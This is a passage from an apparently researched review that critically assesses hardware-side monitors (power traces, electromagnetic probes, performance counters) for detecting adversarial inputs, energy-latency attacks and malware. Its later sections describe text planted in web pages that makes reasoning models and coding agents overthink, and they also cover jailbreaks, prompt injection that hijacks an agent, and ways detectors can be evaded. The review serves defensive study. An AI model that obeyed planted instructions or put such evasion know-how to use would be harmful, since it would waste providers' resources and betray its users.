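The lecture note *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005) proves that this is the correct form for normally distributed data. With n = 100, the divisor is 1.005 standard deviations, so AdvScan would raise an alarm only at about 4.7 standard deviations from the average. The deer in the example would have a p-value of about 0.49 and would not raise an alarm.

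The same issue has come up in genetics, when researchers want to compare one patient with a control group. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data* calls using a one-sample t-test for this "highly unorthodox" and notes its high false positive rate in simulations. It recommends a t-test designed for single cases.

Paul and Zuzak may have used a different calculation from the one they printed. They describe the single new trace as "n = 1", and with 1 in the square root, the divisor would be s, which is almost correct. The paper contains other slips, printing the conditions for the two hypotheses the wrong way round and giving the number of trials in one experiment as both 20,500 and 500. The analysis code or the list of correlations would show which calculation they used.

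Even with the right formula, the true false positive rate could be far from 0.00001. The researchers checked whether the correlations were normally distributed using about 100 per class, far too few to show how often a one-in-100,000 value occurs. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a software manual page from the US standards institute, warns that predictions for a single new observation are sensitive to departures from a normal distribution. Correlations also cannot exceed 1, so if most are close to 1, their distribution will be lopsided.

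### How much the absence of false positives shows

The false positive rate therefore has to come from measurements, but the paper does not report how many of the 318,400 inputs were legitimate. The totals exactly match a design with 100 legitimate inputs per class and, for each of the 50 attack settings, ten adversarial inputs for each pair of original and target classes. For the ten digits, that would be 1,000 legitimate and 45,000 adversarial inputs. If this guess is right, 6,400 of the inputs across both boards, or 2%, were legitimate.

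With no false alarms in 6,400 independent tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.047% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a camera that classifies 30 frames a second would raise about 1,200 false alarms a day. Even that rate would be a great improvement on earlier detectors. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, at least two-thirds of the alarms would be correct.

These figures are valid only if the test inputs were separate from those used to build the templates and distributions, which the paper does not state. It also does not report how AdvScan handled legitimate inputs that the network misclassified. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard networks for two of the three tasks were right about 86.5% of the time on photographs and 92% on spoken words. If the AdvScan networks were similarly accurate and the legitimate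 inputs were a random sample of new ones, the networks should have mislabelled well over a hundred photographs per board, but AdvScan flagged none. Either it accepts ordinary errors, or the test included few of them, for instance because the inputs came from the training data.

### An attacker who only weakened the perturbation

Paul and Zuzak also simulated an attacker who knows how AdvScan works and can see its p-values. The attacker applies a strong perturbation, such as an ε of 0.5, to a legitimate digit or photograph, then weakens it to 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and so on until AdvScan stops raising an alarm. In every trial, the input that passed no longer fooled the network.

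The weakened inputs in this experiment still had altered pixels, but AdvScan did not flag them once the network classified them correctly. AdvScan therefore seems to respond to misclassification, as EMShepherd did, rather than to small alterations as such. This result partly makes up for the paper's lack of a control using random noise of equal size.

It is much weaker evidence that AdvScan is hard to evade, because the attacker did not try to shape the trace. The attacker used the p-values only to decide when to stop, not to choose which pixels to change. A more capable attacker could search for an altered 0 whose class scores resemble those of a real 6, which might also make the final layer's power trace look normal.

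The steps were also coarse. Going straight from an ε of 0.05 to 0.01 could skip a perturbation that fools the network without raising an alarm. Such inputs exist, since 40 attacks in the main test, or about one in 7,800, went undetected even though they weren't designed to evade detection.

### A similar chip gave a weaker signal

AdvScan's results imply a very clear signal. If the correlations for legitimate and adversarial inputs followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would have to be about eight standard deviations apart to produce so few misses at this threshold.

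The traces held much less information in an independent experiment on the same family of microcontrollers. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) tested whether power consumption reveals which pictures a network was trained on. They averaged five traces of each picture. A classifier identified the network's predicted class from these averages 62% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common class. A second classifier reached an AUC of only 0.65 at telling whether the prediction was correct, even though it was trained on both correct and incorrect predictions.

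Two differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. Sanjaya and Mishra used a network that classified only 19% of new pictures correctly, so its class scores may often have been close together. Its mistakes were also ordinary errors, and an attack may leave a more unusual power trace. Still, 62% is low if the final scores affect power consumption as clearly as AdvScan's results suggest.

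The difference between training pictures and new ones was clearest near the last step, where the program finds the highest class score, which supports the choice of the final layer. A simple program goes through the scores in order and updates a record whenever it finds a higher one. The number and timing of these updates depend on the scores, so this step can vary between pictures even though the convolutions before it do not. AdvScan's trigger signals enclose the final layer, but it isn't clear whether they include this comparison.

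A single trace can contain detailed information. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) describes recovering a network's input from one electromagnetic trace when the weights are known. The attack cuts the trace into one piece for each multiplication and finds the input value that best explains all the pieces. But *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this requires many multiplications of the same value, and the experiments also included a network with 500 neurons in its first layer. In the final layer of a ten-class network, each value is multiplied only ten times.

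The order of measurement may also have contributed to AdvScan's results. Sanjaya and Mishra shuffled training and new images when collecting traces for their classifiers, but the AdvScan paper does not give its order. If all the legitimate inputs were recorded before the adversarial ones, a small change in temperature could have shifted the phase and made every attack look abnormal. The evasion test is evidence against such drift being the whole explanation, because the weakest perturbations came last in each sequence and still passed as legitimate.

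### Speed on the chip

Paul and Zuzak report that a microcontroller can run AdvScan itself in about 2.6 milliseconds, with about 1 millisecond for inference and 1.65 for the analysis. The device can either withhold each prediction until the check is complete or act on it immediately and let a second chip raise the alarm later. With a second chip, the total time ranges from 12.6 to 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection. The researchers calculated the transfer times rather than measuring them.

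The 2.6 milliseconds and the 99.987% accuracy may come from different set-ups. The converters built into the two microcontrollers take only 5.14 and 5.33 million samples a second. A converter needs more than two samples per cycle to record a frequency properly, so these converters can record signals only up to about 2.6 MHz, a tenth of the 26.25 MHz that AdvScan uses. At best, the signal would appear at a false, lower frequency, and the filter would need redesigning.

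The built-in converters would also record a different part of the computation. At their sampling rate, 5,000 samples take almost a millisecond, which is as long as the stated time for the entire inference and about twenty times as long as the window used with the external converter. The paper gives no separate detection results for the built-in converters, so it does not show that AdvScan works without external equipment.

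The stated inference time of 0.96 milliseconds is surprisingly short for the larger networks. In *Edge Impulse* (2022), which describes a platform for developing such models, the image classification task from the same benchmark took 191 to 554 milliseconds on three small boards, even with 8-bit numbers. The AdvScan figure may refer to the small digit network or to only part of an inference. An additional 1.65 milliseconds would hardly matter for a network that takes 200 milliseconds.

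### Recalibration and drift

The user has to repeat the preparation for every device and after any substantial change to the network. Paul and Zuzak calibrated their two boards separately and do not report trying one board's templates on a second board of the same model. They took the legitimate inputs from the training data, which the buyer of a sealed model might not have. A buyer without that data would need to collect about 100 suitable inputs for every class.

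AdvScan also cannot distinguish an attack from a hardware fault, an ageing chip or a change in operating conditions. The researchers recommend recalibrating periodically to prevent false alarms from slow drift, but they do not report how the correlations change with temperature or over weeks of use, so it isn't known how often recalibration would be needed. It also has to be done when no attacker can supply inputs, because otherwise adversarial traces could be included in the baseline for normal behaviour.

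## Counters built into an AI accelerator

EMShepherd and AdvScan infer what a network is doing from signals measured outside the chip. In *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025) proposed putting the monitor inside the accelerator. In their design, SAMURAI, an "AI Performance Counter" summarises each layer's output, and an analysis engine called TANTO uses these summaries to classify the input as adversarial or not. They report an accuracy of up to 97%, but they measured it with software that imitates the counters.

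### What the counters record

Unlike a CPU's counters, the AI Performance Counter would record figures specific to neural networks:

- the number and share of zeros in each layer's output
- the average, largest and smallest activation in dense layers, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before
- the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how evenly their values are spread
- the number of arithmetic operations in each layer
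- operations per second and pictures per second

Most of these need little circuitry. To count zeros, a chip only has to compare each activation with zero as it leaves the arithmetic units, and add one to a register when they match. A running total gives the average. Entropy takes more work, because the chip has to sort the values into groups and calculate

H = −Σ p · log p

where p is the share of values in each group.

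In this study, the operation counts cannot help detect attacks, because VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet perform the same operations for every picture. Any signal has to come from the activations or the timing.

### From a picture to an alarm

Suppose the chip receives an altered picture of a cat, which the network labels "dog". As each layer runs, a component called the Neuro Scope passes the layer's activations to the counters, and a small control circuit stores the readings in protected memory. To use invented numbers, a layer with 200,704 outputs might produce 102,359 zeros (51%) for the altered picture and 100,352 (50%) for the original.

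TANTO compares the readings with patterns it has learned from labelled examples of legitimate and adversarial pictures. If the readings look adversarial, it alerts the user or stops the computation.

TANTO's list of metrics does not include the predicted class. EMShepherd and AdvScan check whether a trace is normal for the predicted class, such as "dog", whereas TANTO looks for differences between legitimate and adversarial pictures in general.

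### Detection accuracy

Rahaman and colleagues ran each dataset's test pictures through a trained network and recorded the metrics. They then altered every picture with DeepFool and recorded the metrics again. They trained six types of detector on these two labelled groups. The best was an LSTM, a neural network designed to process sequences. The table gives its accuracy.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
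|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| ResNet-18 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| AlexNet | 96% | 97% | 98% |

The average is 97%, so the "up to 97%" in the abstract slightly understates the best results. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the readings, reached 91 to 95%, so most of the difference between the two groups was simple enough for this method to detect.

The paper does not give false positive rates. If the LSTM made errors equally often on legitimate and adversarial pictures, it flagged about 3% of the legitimate ones. With one adversarial input in a thousand, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. The abstract says that SAMURAI significantly outperforms conventional software-based approaches, but the results include no test of a software detector.

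### DeepFool leaves the network undecided

DeepFool was the only attack in the experiment, so every detector was trained and tested on it. The paper criticises existing software defences for mainly targeting one attack, but its results have the same limitation.

DeepFool is a particularly poor choice for a single test because it moves a picture just across the boundary between two classes, which leaves the network almost undecided between them. The entropy of the network's output is about 1 bit if it gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, but only 0.08 bits if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. A detector could learn to recognise this indecision, a possibility the paper does not discuss. PGD often keeps going after crossing the boundary and can make a network confidently wrong, so a detector trained on DeepFool might miss it.

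The detector probably picks up more than the network's indecision. It was 98% accurate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, so if half the test pictures were legitimate, it flagged at most 4% of the legitimate ones. A network choosing among 100 classes is likely to be unsure about a larger share than that.

On MNIST, the altered pixels alone might be enough to trigger the detector. A faint perturbation makes the black background uneven, which could raise the entropy of the first layer's output even if the network still reads the digit correctly. Random noise of equal size would do the same, but Rahaman and colleagues did not test it. They also did not report how the detector handled legitimate images that the network misclassified.

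### Software in place of the counters

The paper describes no finished chip, FPGA prototype or circuit simulation. Its algorithms collect the readings with hooks, which are functions that machine-learning software calls with a layer's output when the layer runs. The results show what a detector can learn from these statistics, but not whether a chip could collect them fast enough.

The paper gives figures for time but not for area or power. Without the monitor, the networks took 0.52 to 1.4 seconds to classify one picture, which is very slow for pictures of this size. A fast GPU can classify several in 30 milliseconds. TANTO added 0.034 to 0.365 seconds. The paper reports this overhead as 3.9 to 20.7% of the new total time, which is an increase of 4 to 26% over the original inference time. The combined times are exactly the sum of the inference and TANTO times, so they include no time for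 the counters themselves. The longest delays were for ResNet-101, for which the paper gives no detection accuracy.

The order of measurement could have affected the two speed metrics. In the published algorithms, all the legitimate pictures are measured first. Each adversarial picture is then measured immediately after DeepFool creates it. DeepFool runs the network several times to do this, which could leave the processor warmer or its caches fuller. The activation statistics are not affected, because a given picture produces the same number of zeros at any temperature. Retraining the detectors without the speed metrics would show whether timing contributed.

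### Estimates of the hardware cost

The group published a journal version of SAMURAI in 2026 and then adapted the counters to a different threat. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses them to look for bit-flip attacks, which corrupt a network's stored weights. To estimate the monitor's overhead, the group used a design program to convert it into a circuit layout at the level of logic gates, for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. The monitor added less than 4% to the accelerator's area and less than 3% to its energy use, and inference took about 10% longer. The accelerator's own area is also an estimate, scaled from measurements of an older research chip called Eyeriss.

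These overheads are for a different detector from the one used in the accuracy tests. The circuit contains a tiny neural network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. The detection results, up to 98% on image classifiers, come from a combination of three much larger models, run on a GPU with software hooks in place of the counters. Rahaman and colleagues disclose this difference, but they do not report the tiny network's accuracy.

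The timing estimate is hard to interpret. The inference times without the monitor, such as 0.62 seconds for AlexNet and 1.27 seconds for VGG-16, are identical to figures in the SAMURAI paper. The monitor adds 60 to 144 milliseconds, which would be at least six million cycles at a clock speed of 100 MHz. The *BARE-AI* paper gives the detector's decision time as about six cycles, so collecting the statistics would have to account for almost all of the added time.

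The loss was among the most informative metrics, but calculating a classifier's loss normally requires the correct label. A device in use does not have this label, and the paper does not explain how the chip would obtain it.

The detection results are weak evidence about adversarial inputs, because a flipped bit stays in memory and can disturb every later inference, while an adversarial picture affects only its own. Even with this lasting effect to detect, the false alarm rate was 2.9 to 4.2% in tests with one to eight random flips. Unlike SAMURAI's tests, those by Rahaman and colleagues included an unfamiliar attack. When they trained their detector on one kind of bit-flip attack and tested it on another, accuracy fell only from 95.5 to 93.8%.

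*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used similar counters to look for a third threat, malicious code in machine-learning software, and obtained an AUC of 0.492, no better than guessing.

*Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, by Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, recommends AI performance counters as a passive, low-overhead way to observe small devices, and *TERMon* (2026) proposes another hardware monitor for such devices. But in October 2026 the *BARE-AI* paper still listed testing the counters on a chip or FPGA as future work.

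### When zeros change the load

SAMURAI's main signal is a summary of the network's activations, so it is closer to a software detector that reads activations than to a monitor of time, energy or memory traffic. Its results are evidence that DeepFool changes the values inside a network, as any attack must to change the answer, but not that it changes the hardware load.

The number of zeros affects the load on some hardware. *FeatureBleed* (2026) found that Intel's AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit in recent Xeon processors, ran faster when its inputs contained more zeros. One type of operation used 12 nanojoules when all its inputs were zeros and 15 when they were all ones. If energy changes in proportion to the share of zeros, raising that share from 50 to 51% would save about 0.03 nanojoules per operation, or 0.2%. A power probe would have to detect this difference amid the chip's other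 activity, whereas a built-in counter would directly record the 2,007 extra zeros in the layer processing the altered cat image.

*FeatureBleed* also reports zero-skipping on an Nvidia A100, although Bhalachandra and colleagues had found no sign of it on that GPU. Lower energy use would not prove that the GPU skips zeros, because multiplying by zero also switches fewer bits and so uses less energy.

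The SAMURAI paper does not report whether DeepFool raised or lowered the number of zeros, so it is unclear whether the attack would make a zero-skipping chip do more or less work.

In analog accelerators, the calculation and the load are almost the same thing. These chips store weights as electrical conductances (G) and apply the inputs as voltages (V). The current through each column of the circuit is then

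I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

which is the sum a neuron has to calculate. *DetectX* (2021) monitored such currents and found that adversarial inputs produced higher readings in the first layer than legitimate ones. This is a difference in load in the literal sense, but the two groups overlapped too much for reliable detection from these readings alone.

### A cleaner signal that needs the chip maker

Unlike external probes, built-in counters need no positioning, have no electrical noise to average out, and should give the same counts for the same picture on any two chips of the same design. But counts still vary naturally between pictures, so another legitimate picture of a cat might also produce 2,007 more zeros than the first.

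The main drawback is that only the chip's designer can connect counters to the accelerator's internal data, so a software update cannot add them to devices already in use. An FPGA is a partial exception because its owner can reconfigure the circuits, but only with access to the accelerator's design.

Each network also needs its own trained detector, and SAMURAI's training method requires adversarial examples. DeepFool, one method of generating them, uses the network's gradients. In the driver-assistance camera example, the company that licensed the sealed perception software could not compute these gradients, so the software vendor would have to supply a trained detector. The company could use this detector without seeing the network's internals, because in the BARE-AI design only the verdict and, optionally, the number of the suspicious layer leave the chip.

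A vendor with full access to the network can try this method without new hardware by using software hooks to collect the same statistics on an existing device, as Rahaman and colleagues did. Dedicated counters might do this with less delay, and they would be harder to disable. In BARE-AI, only trusted firmware can change the counters' settings, so an ordinary malicious program could not simply switch them off.

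## Inputs made to increase computation

In the experiments described so far, the attacker wanted a wrong answer, and any change in the hardware load was a side effect. Other attackers deliberately increase the load, building inputs that waste time or energy to drain a battery, delay a safety system or run up a bill. The model's answer may stay correct. These inputs should be the easiest kind for a hardware monitor to detect.

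### Fewer zeros and more tokens

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) described two ways an input can require more computation than another of the same size. For image classifiers, the main way is to produce fewer zero activations, which adds work on chips that skip calculations with zeros.

Language models give attackers much more room to increase computation because their work depends on the number of tokens, or word fragments, they read and write. Common words are one token each, while unfamiliar words are split into several. For example, "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but seven when one letter is wrong. A translation model also runs once for each token it writes and stops when it produces an end-of-sentence marker, so an input that delays the marker makes the model run more times.

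Shumailov and colleagues searched for computationally demanding inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most demanding ones found so far. The table compares the GPU energy used to process random strings and sponge examples with the energy used for ordinary text of the same length.

| Task | Characters | Random text | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× |
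| Resolving pronouns | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
| English to French (2014 model) | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× |
| English to Russian (2019 model) | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× |

Most of the extra energy came from longer running times. The German translations took 26.5 times as long, so a defender could have detected them by timing alone. In a test on Microsoft's online translator, 50-character inputs raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

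The random strings are a useful control because nobody had optimised them. On the pronoun task, processing them still took 13.5 times as much energy as processing ordinary text. A monitor that flagged high energy use on that task would also flag a corrupted file or accidental typing.

### Image classifiers used 2 to 4% more energy

Shumailov and colleagues estimated the energy needed to process pictures by simulating a chip that skips calculations with zeros. On seven networks, pictures from the more effective of their two attacks took 2.1 to 3.6% more energy to process than ordinary photographs. Random pictures took up to 5% less energy than photographs because they activated fewer neurons.

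The number of zeros also varied by class for ordinary photographs. In ResNet-18, greenhouses and howler monkeys produced the fewest zeros, and wings and spotlights the most. This gives some support to the idea of a class mismatch, because it links a picture's class to the work a zero-skipping chip has to do. But ordinary pictures from classes with few zeros could also raise false alarms. Shumailov and colleagues point out that an attacker could drain a device by sending it unaltered pictures from these classes.

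They also measured a real CPU running MobileNet. They shuffled the pictures and let the temperature settle over about 30,000 inferences, which are better precautions than most of the detection studies report. Sponge examples used 1.5% more energy, and about 100 readings of each kind were enough to establish this. If the averages of 100 readings were three standard errors apart, the gap was about 0.42 standard deviations. A detector using a single reading would then have an AUC of about 0.62 and, at a false positive rate of 1%, would catch only about 3% of the sponge examples.

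On a GPU, the readings varied by more than 15%, and the researchers could not evaluate them. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that GPU readings differed statistically, but their appendix does not support this claim.

*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) examines how uniform surfaces in a picture affect the number of zero activations, and describes simpler attacks that work about as well as the original ones in a fraction of the time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, still attributes the attacks' effect on image networks to the loss of these zeros. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applies sponge attacks to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses.

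### Networks that stop early

Some image classifiers use less computation on easier images. An early-exit network has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers, and if one of them gives an answer with a high enough confidence score, the network returns it and skips the remaining layers. Other designs run to the final layer but skip individual blocks of layers before it. A clear photograph of a common object might therefore need much less computation than a cluttered one.

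Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tested whether ordinary misclassification attacks slow down early-exit networks. They scored how well each network used its exits. A network that never stopped early scored 0, and one that almost always stopped very early scored nearly 1. The table gives these scores for CIFAR-10, with accuracy in brackets. The two PGD versions were designed for networks with several exits, and the universal attack adds the same perturbation to every picture.

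| Pictures | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.77 (89%) | 0.52 (87%) | 0.83 (87%) |
| PGD, average | 0.85 (10%) | 0.82 (1%) | 0.93 (3%) |
| PGD, maximum | 0.81 (27%) | 0.70 (6%) | 0.89 (12%) |
| Universal | 0.71 (68%) | 0.55 (44%) | 0.77 (60%) |

Both PGD versions made all three networks faster. The most damaging attack in the table reduced ResNet-56's accuracy from 87% to 1% while raising its exit score from 0.52 to 0.82. The early classifiers were wrong but confident, so the network stopped sooner. A monitor that flags extra computation would have missed this attack, and one that flags unusually little computation would also have flagged easy photographs.

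Standard PGD had the opposite effect on VGG-16, lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.55. This result is hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' conclusion that existing attacks cause no meaningful slowdown. A safer conclusion is that a misclassification attack can change the load in either direction.

To slow the networks down reliably, Hong and colleagues had to design an attack that keeps every early classifier from making a confident prediction. The attack removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits. In a simulated system that ran the first layers on a small device and the rest in the cloud, responses took 1.5 to 5 times as long, partly because the device had to send more pictures to the cloud.

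### DeepPerform

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DeepPerform*, trained a neural network to generate such perturbations in less than 10 milliseconds each. They intended it as a testing tool, so that developers could find costly inputs before releasing a product. They tried it on two networks that skip blocks (SkipNet and BlockDrop) and two designs that stop early (RaNet and DeepShallow), and measured energy on an Nvidia Jetson TX2. These are the results when no pixel value could change by more than 0.03:

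| Network and dataset | Operations for unaltered pictures (millions) | Average increase in operations | Average increase in energy, CPU | Average increase in energy, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 195–337 | 31% | 31% | 12% |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | 73–228 | 38% | 26% | 20% |
| RaNet, CIFAR-100 | 32–189 | 182% | 144% | 197% |
| DeepShallow, CIFAR-100 | 39–252 | 158% | 180% | 178% |
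| DeepShallow, house numbers | 39–253 | 228% | 260% | 88% |

The largest increase for any single picture was 552%, on DeepShallow with CIFAR-100. Unaltered pictures there took between 38.68 million and 252.2 million operations, and the maximum is 552% more than the minimum. On RaNet, the largest increase was 499%, which also matches the difference between the minimum and maximum for unaltered pictures. These attacks made an easy picture take as many operations as a hard one, but no more than that, so a monitor that measures only the load cannot distinguish an attacked picture from a hard unaltered one.

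Random changes may have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues ran a test on a phone, comparing unaltered pictures with versions that had what they describe as random perturbations added. A charge that lasted for 10,000 unaltered pictures lasted for 3,576 to 6,332 altered ones. If the perturbations were random, noise alone increased the energy per picture by 58 to 180%. The paper does not give their size, so they may have been much stronger than the ones DeepPerform generates.

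Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect pictures made to increase computation. It uses the activations of the first layer rather than the hardware load, so a device can reject such a picture before doing most of the computation. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for four of the five combinations of network and dataset. For DeepShallow on CIFAR-100, it was 0.59 for one type of perturbation and 0.38, worse than guessing, for another. Retraining the networks on these pictures reduced the extra computation but left every network with an accuracy below 20%.

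### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where L_in, L_rp and L_out are the numbers of tokens in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and κ is the average cost of a token. The model decides for itself how long to reason, so L_rp can vary enormously between prompts of the same length.

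*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) placed text in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering a user's question. The text made the model reason for longer, usually without making the answer worse. Across nine models, reasoning tokens rose by up to 13, 46 and 12 times on three sets of questions. The effect was sometimes small. On one task, DeepSeek-R1 used only about 1.4 times as many tokens.

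A 2026 revision added tests on coding agents, which write and run software. Planted text increased reasoning up to 4.3 times in Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and the resulting programs still passed all their tests. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for the older Claude 3.7, though part of this difference may be because newer models reason for longer in general.

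ReasoningBomb works through the user's own prompt. Its short, natural-sounding prompts led to an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens. When these prompts made up 10% of requests in a simulation, they took up 64.3% of the computing time, so each must have taken about 16 times as long as an ordinary request. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on OpenAI's o1 with factual questions, reasoning grew by only 10 to 20%.

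### Hard questions cost as much as attacks

An increase of 46 times seems easy to detect, but it is so large mainly because the original questions were easy. These are average numbers of reasoning tokens for o1 in the OverThink experiments:

| Request | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Question about a short passage | 160 |
| Same kind of question, with planted text | 7,440 |
| Problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | 6,259 |
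| Sudoku puzzle | 20,588 |

Liu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary requests. But its average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, measured on models other than o1, is slightly below o1's average for a Sudoku puzzle. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the average Sudoku and many of the olympiad problems.

If one request in a thousand is an attack and 1% of legitimate requests need just as much reasoning, a monitor that catches every attack by the length of its reasoning would be right in only about 9% of its alarms. The monitor would not need hardware measurements, because the provider already counts the tokens.

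It is more promising to compare the load with what the request should need. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting a reasoning budget from the user's question alone, since an attacker who controls a web page cannot change the question. Seven thousand tokens would be suspicious for a question about a date but not for an olympiad problem. They have not tested this, and a harmless but difficult source document could also push the reasoning over budget. They also suggest reading the reasoning itself, where the unrelated work would be visible.

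A provider can limit the damage without identifying attackers. Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring the resources that ordinary inputs use before release, then stopping any inference that exceeds a set limit. This caps the resources each request can use, but it also cuts off legitimate users whose requests are unusually demanding, and an attacker can still send many requests just below the limit.

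### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Many attacks on language models are not meant to waste computation. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads. Neither has to be longer than a legitimate prompt. In a standard language model, two prompts with equal numbers of input and output tokens require essentially the same operations, regardless of their content.

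Answer length could make energy use a misleading sign of a jailbreak. A successful jailbreak may use more energy than a failed one because refusals are often short, but a harmless request for a recipe also gets a full answer and could use just as much.

A fair test would compare the energy, running time or processor counters of malicious and legitimate prompts of equal length that produce equally long answers. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that did this. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that BERT models drew more power on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, so a jailbreak containing strange strings might stand out for the same reason as an unusual but legitimate document.

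*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produced activations of broadly similar average size, especially in Llama and Mistral models, but that the activations differed consistently at particular layers. A defence that used these differences to bypass selected layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. This defence needs access to the activations, and the similar averages make it less likely that a coarse power reading could distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

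*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the closest hardware study, monitors what an AI agent does after an attack. Two radio receivers near a laptop recorded the laptop's electromagnetic signals while an agent used tools such as databases and file compression. A hijacked agent may run different tools, which can load the processor, memory and disk differently for seconds at a time. The detector caught every attack with a false positive rate of 1.16% (AUC 0.9945). At one attack per thousand recordings, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

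These signals come from the programs the agent runs, so the result does not show that a malicious prompt itself causes an unusual load. An injection that made the agent email the wrong person with its usual email tool might produce a normal signal. The detector also had trouble telling ordinary tools apart, with an average F1 score of only 0.146 for 16 tools.

The way Gan and colleagues collected their data may also have helped the detector. Each of their smaller datasets contains either harmless tools in 8-second recordings or attacks in 20-second ones, and the researchers describe the recordings in the main dataset as mixed. If harmless and malicious recordings there also differed in length or came from separate sessions, the detector could have learned those differences. The researchers corrected for temperature and say they generally tested on collection cycles left out of training, which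 reduces this risk. When they repeated the experiment at other radio frequencies, accuracy was 88.3%.

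## What happened when performance counters were used to detect malware

ClawGuard looked for unusual programs rather than unusual inputs. Researchers have been trying to do this with CPU counters for much longer. Demme, Maycock and colleagues reported in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* (2013) that counters could identify malware on Android and Linux devices, and that examining a few variants of a malware family was enough to detect many others. Later studies tested these claims under more realistic conditions.

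### Recordings of the same program in training and test data

In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (2018), Zhou, Gupta and colleagues ran 962 malicious and 962 benign programs on Windows 7 computers with AMD processors. They ran each program 32 times, for a minute each time, and read six counters a thousand times a second, which gave 61,568 recordings.

In several earlier studies, researchers shuffled their recordings before dividing them, so the same program could appear in both the training and the test data. A detector tested this way only has to recognise programs from its training data, which antivirus software can do by comparing files. Zhou and colleagues therefore divided their data in two ways, by recording and by program, using 90% for training each time. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different divisions. The table gives the F1 scores. Flagging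 everything as malware would score 67%.

| Detector | One test, split by recording | One test, split by program | Average of repeated tests, by recording | Average of repeated tests, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| AdaBoost | 75.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
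| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

In the single test, every detector did worse on unfamiliar programs, and the neural network did far worse. But the average scores across different divisions of the data hardly changed, and AdaBoost's improved slightly. Only the spread of the scores grew consistently. The drop in the single test was probably mostly due to chance in how the data was divided, so the experiment is weaker evidence of inflated scores than Zhou and colleagues suggest.

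The stricter split may also have been too easy. The malware came from only 35 families, so most test samples probably had close relatives in the training data. Benign programs also had internet access and, if they had a window, received random clicks and keystrokes, while malware ran without internet access on a fresh copy of Windows. Zhou and colleagues argue that the difference in network access did not affect the results, but a detector could have learned to classify programs, including ones it had never seen, by recognising these conditions.

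Even these scores are too low for practical use. The random forest's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 14.5% of benign recordings. At that rate, it would flag about 190 of the 1,323 programs in a default Windows 7 installation. Zhou and colleagues give 264, but they calculated it from the share of alarms that were false rather than the share of benign recordings that were flagged.

They also added ransomware to the text editor Notepad++, where it encrypted one file every five seconds. Five of their six detectors missed it completely. The ransomware's effect on the counters was too small to stand out from the editor's normal activity.

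### Counts that vary between identical runs

Das, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, reviewed 41 security papers that used counters. All 41 recommended counters for security, but only four acknowledged that counts can differ between identical runs. Of the papers they reviewed in fields such as performance analysis and high-performance computing, more than 45% advised against using counters, mainly because of this variation and because events differ between processors.

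Some errors come from the processor itself. Das and colleagues ran a tiny program that repeats one memory operation a million times. The counters should have shown 1,000,007 instructions and no branches, but they showed 253 instructions and 246 branches. The processor did not count each repetition as an instruction, and it added one to both counts for every page fault, a pause in which the operating system supplies more memory.

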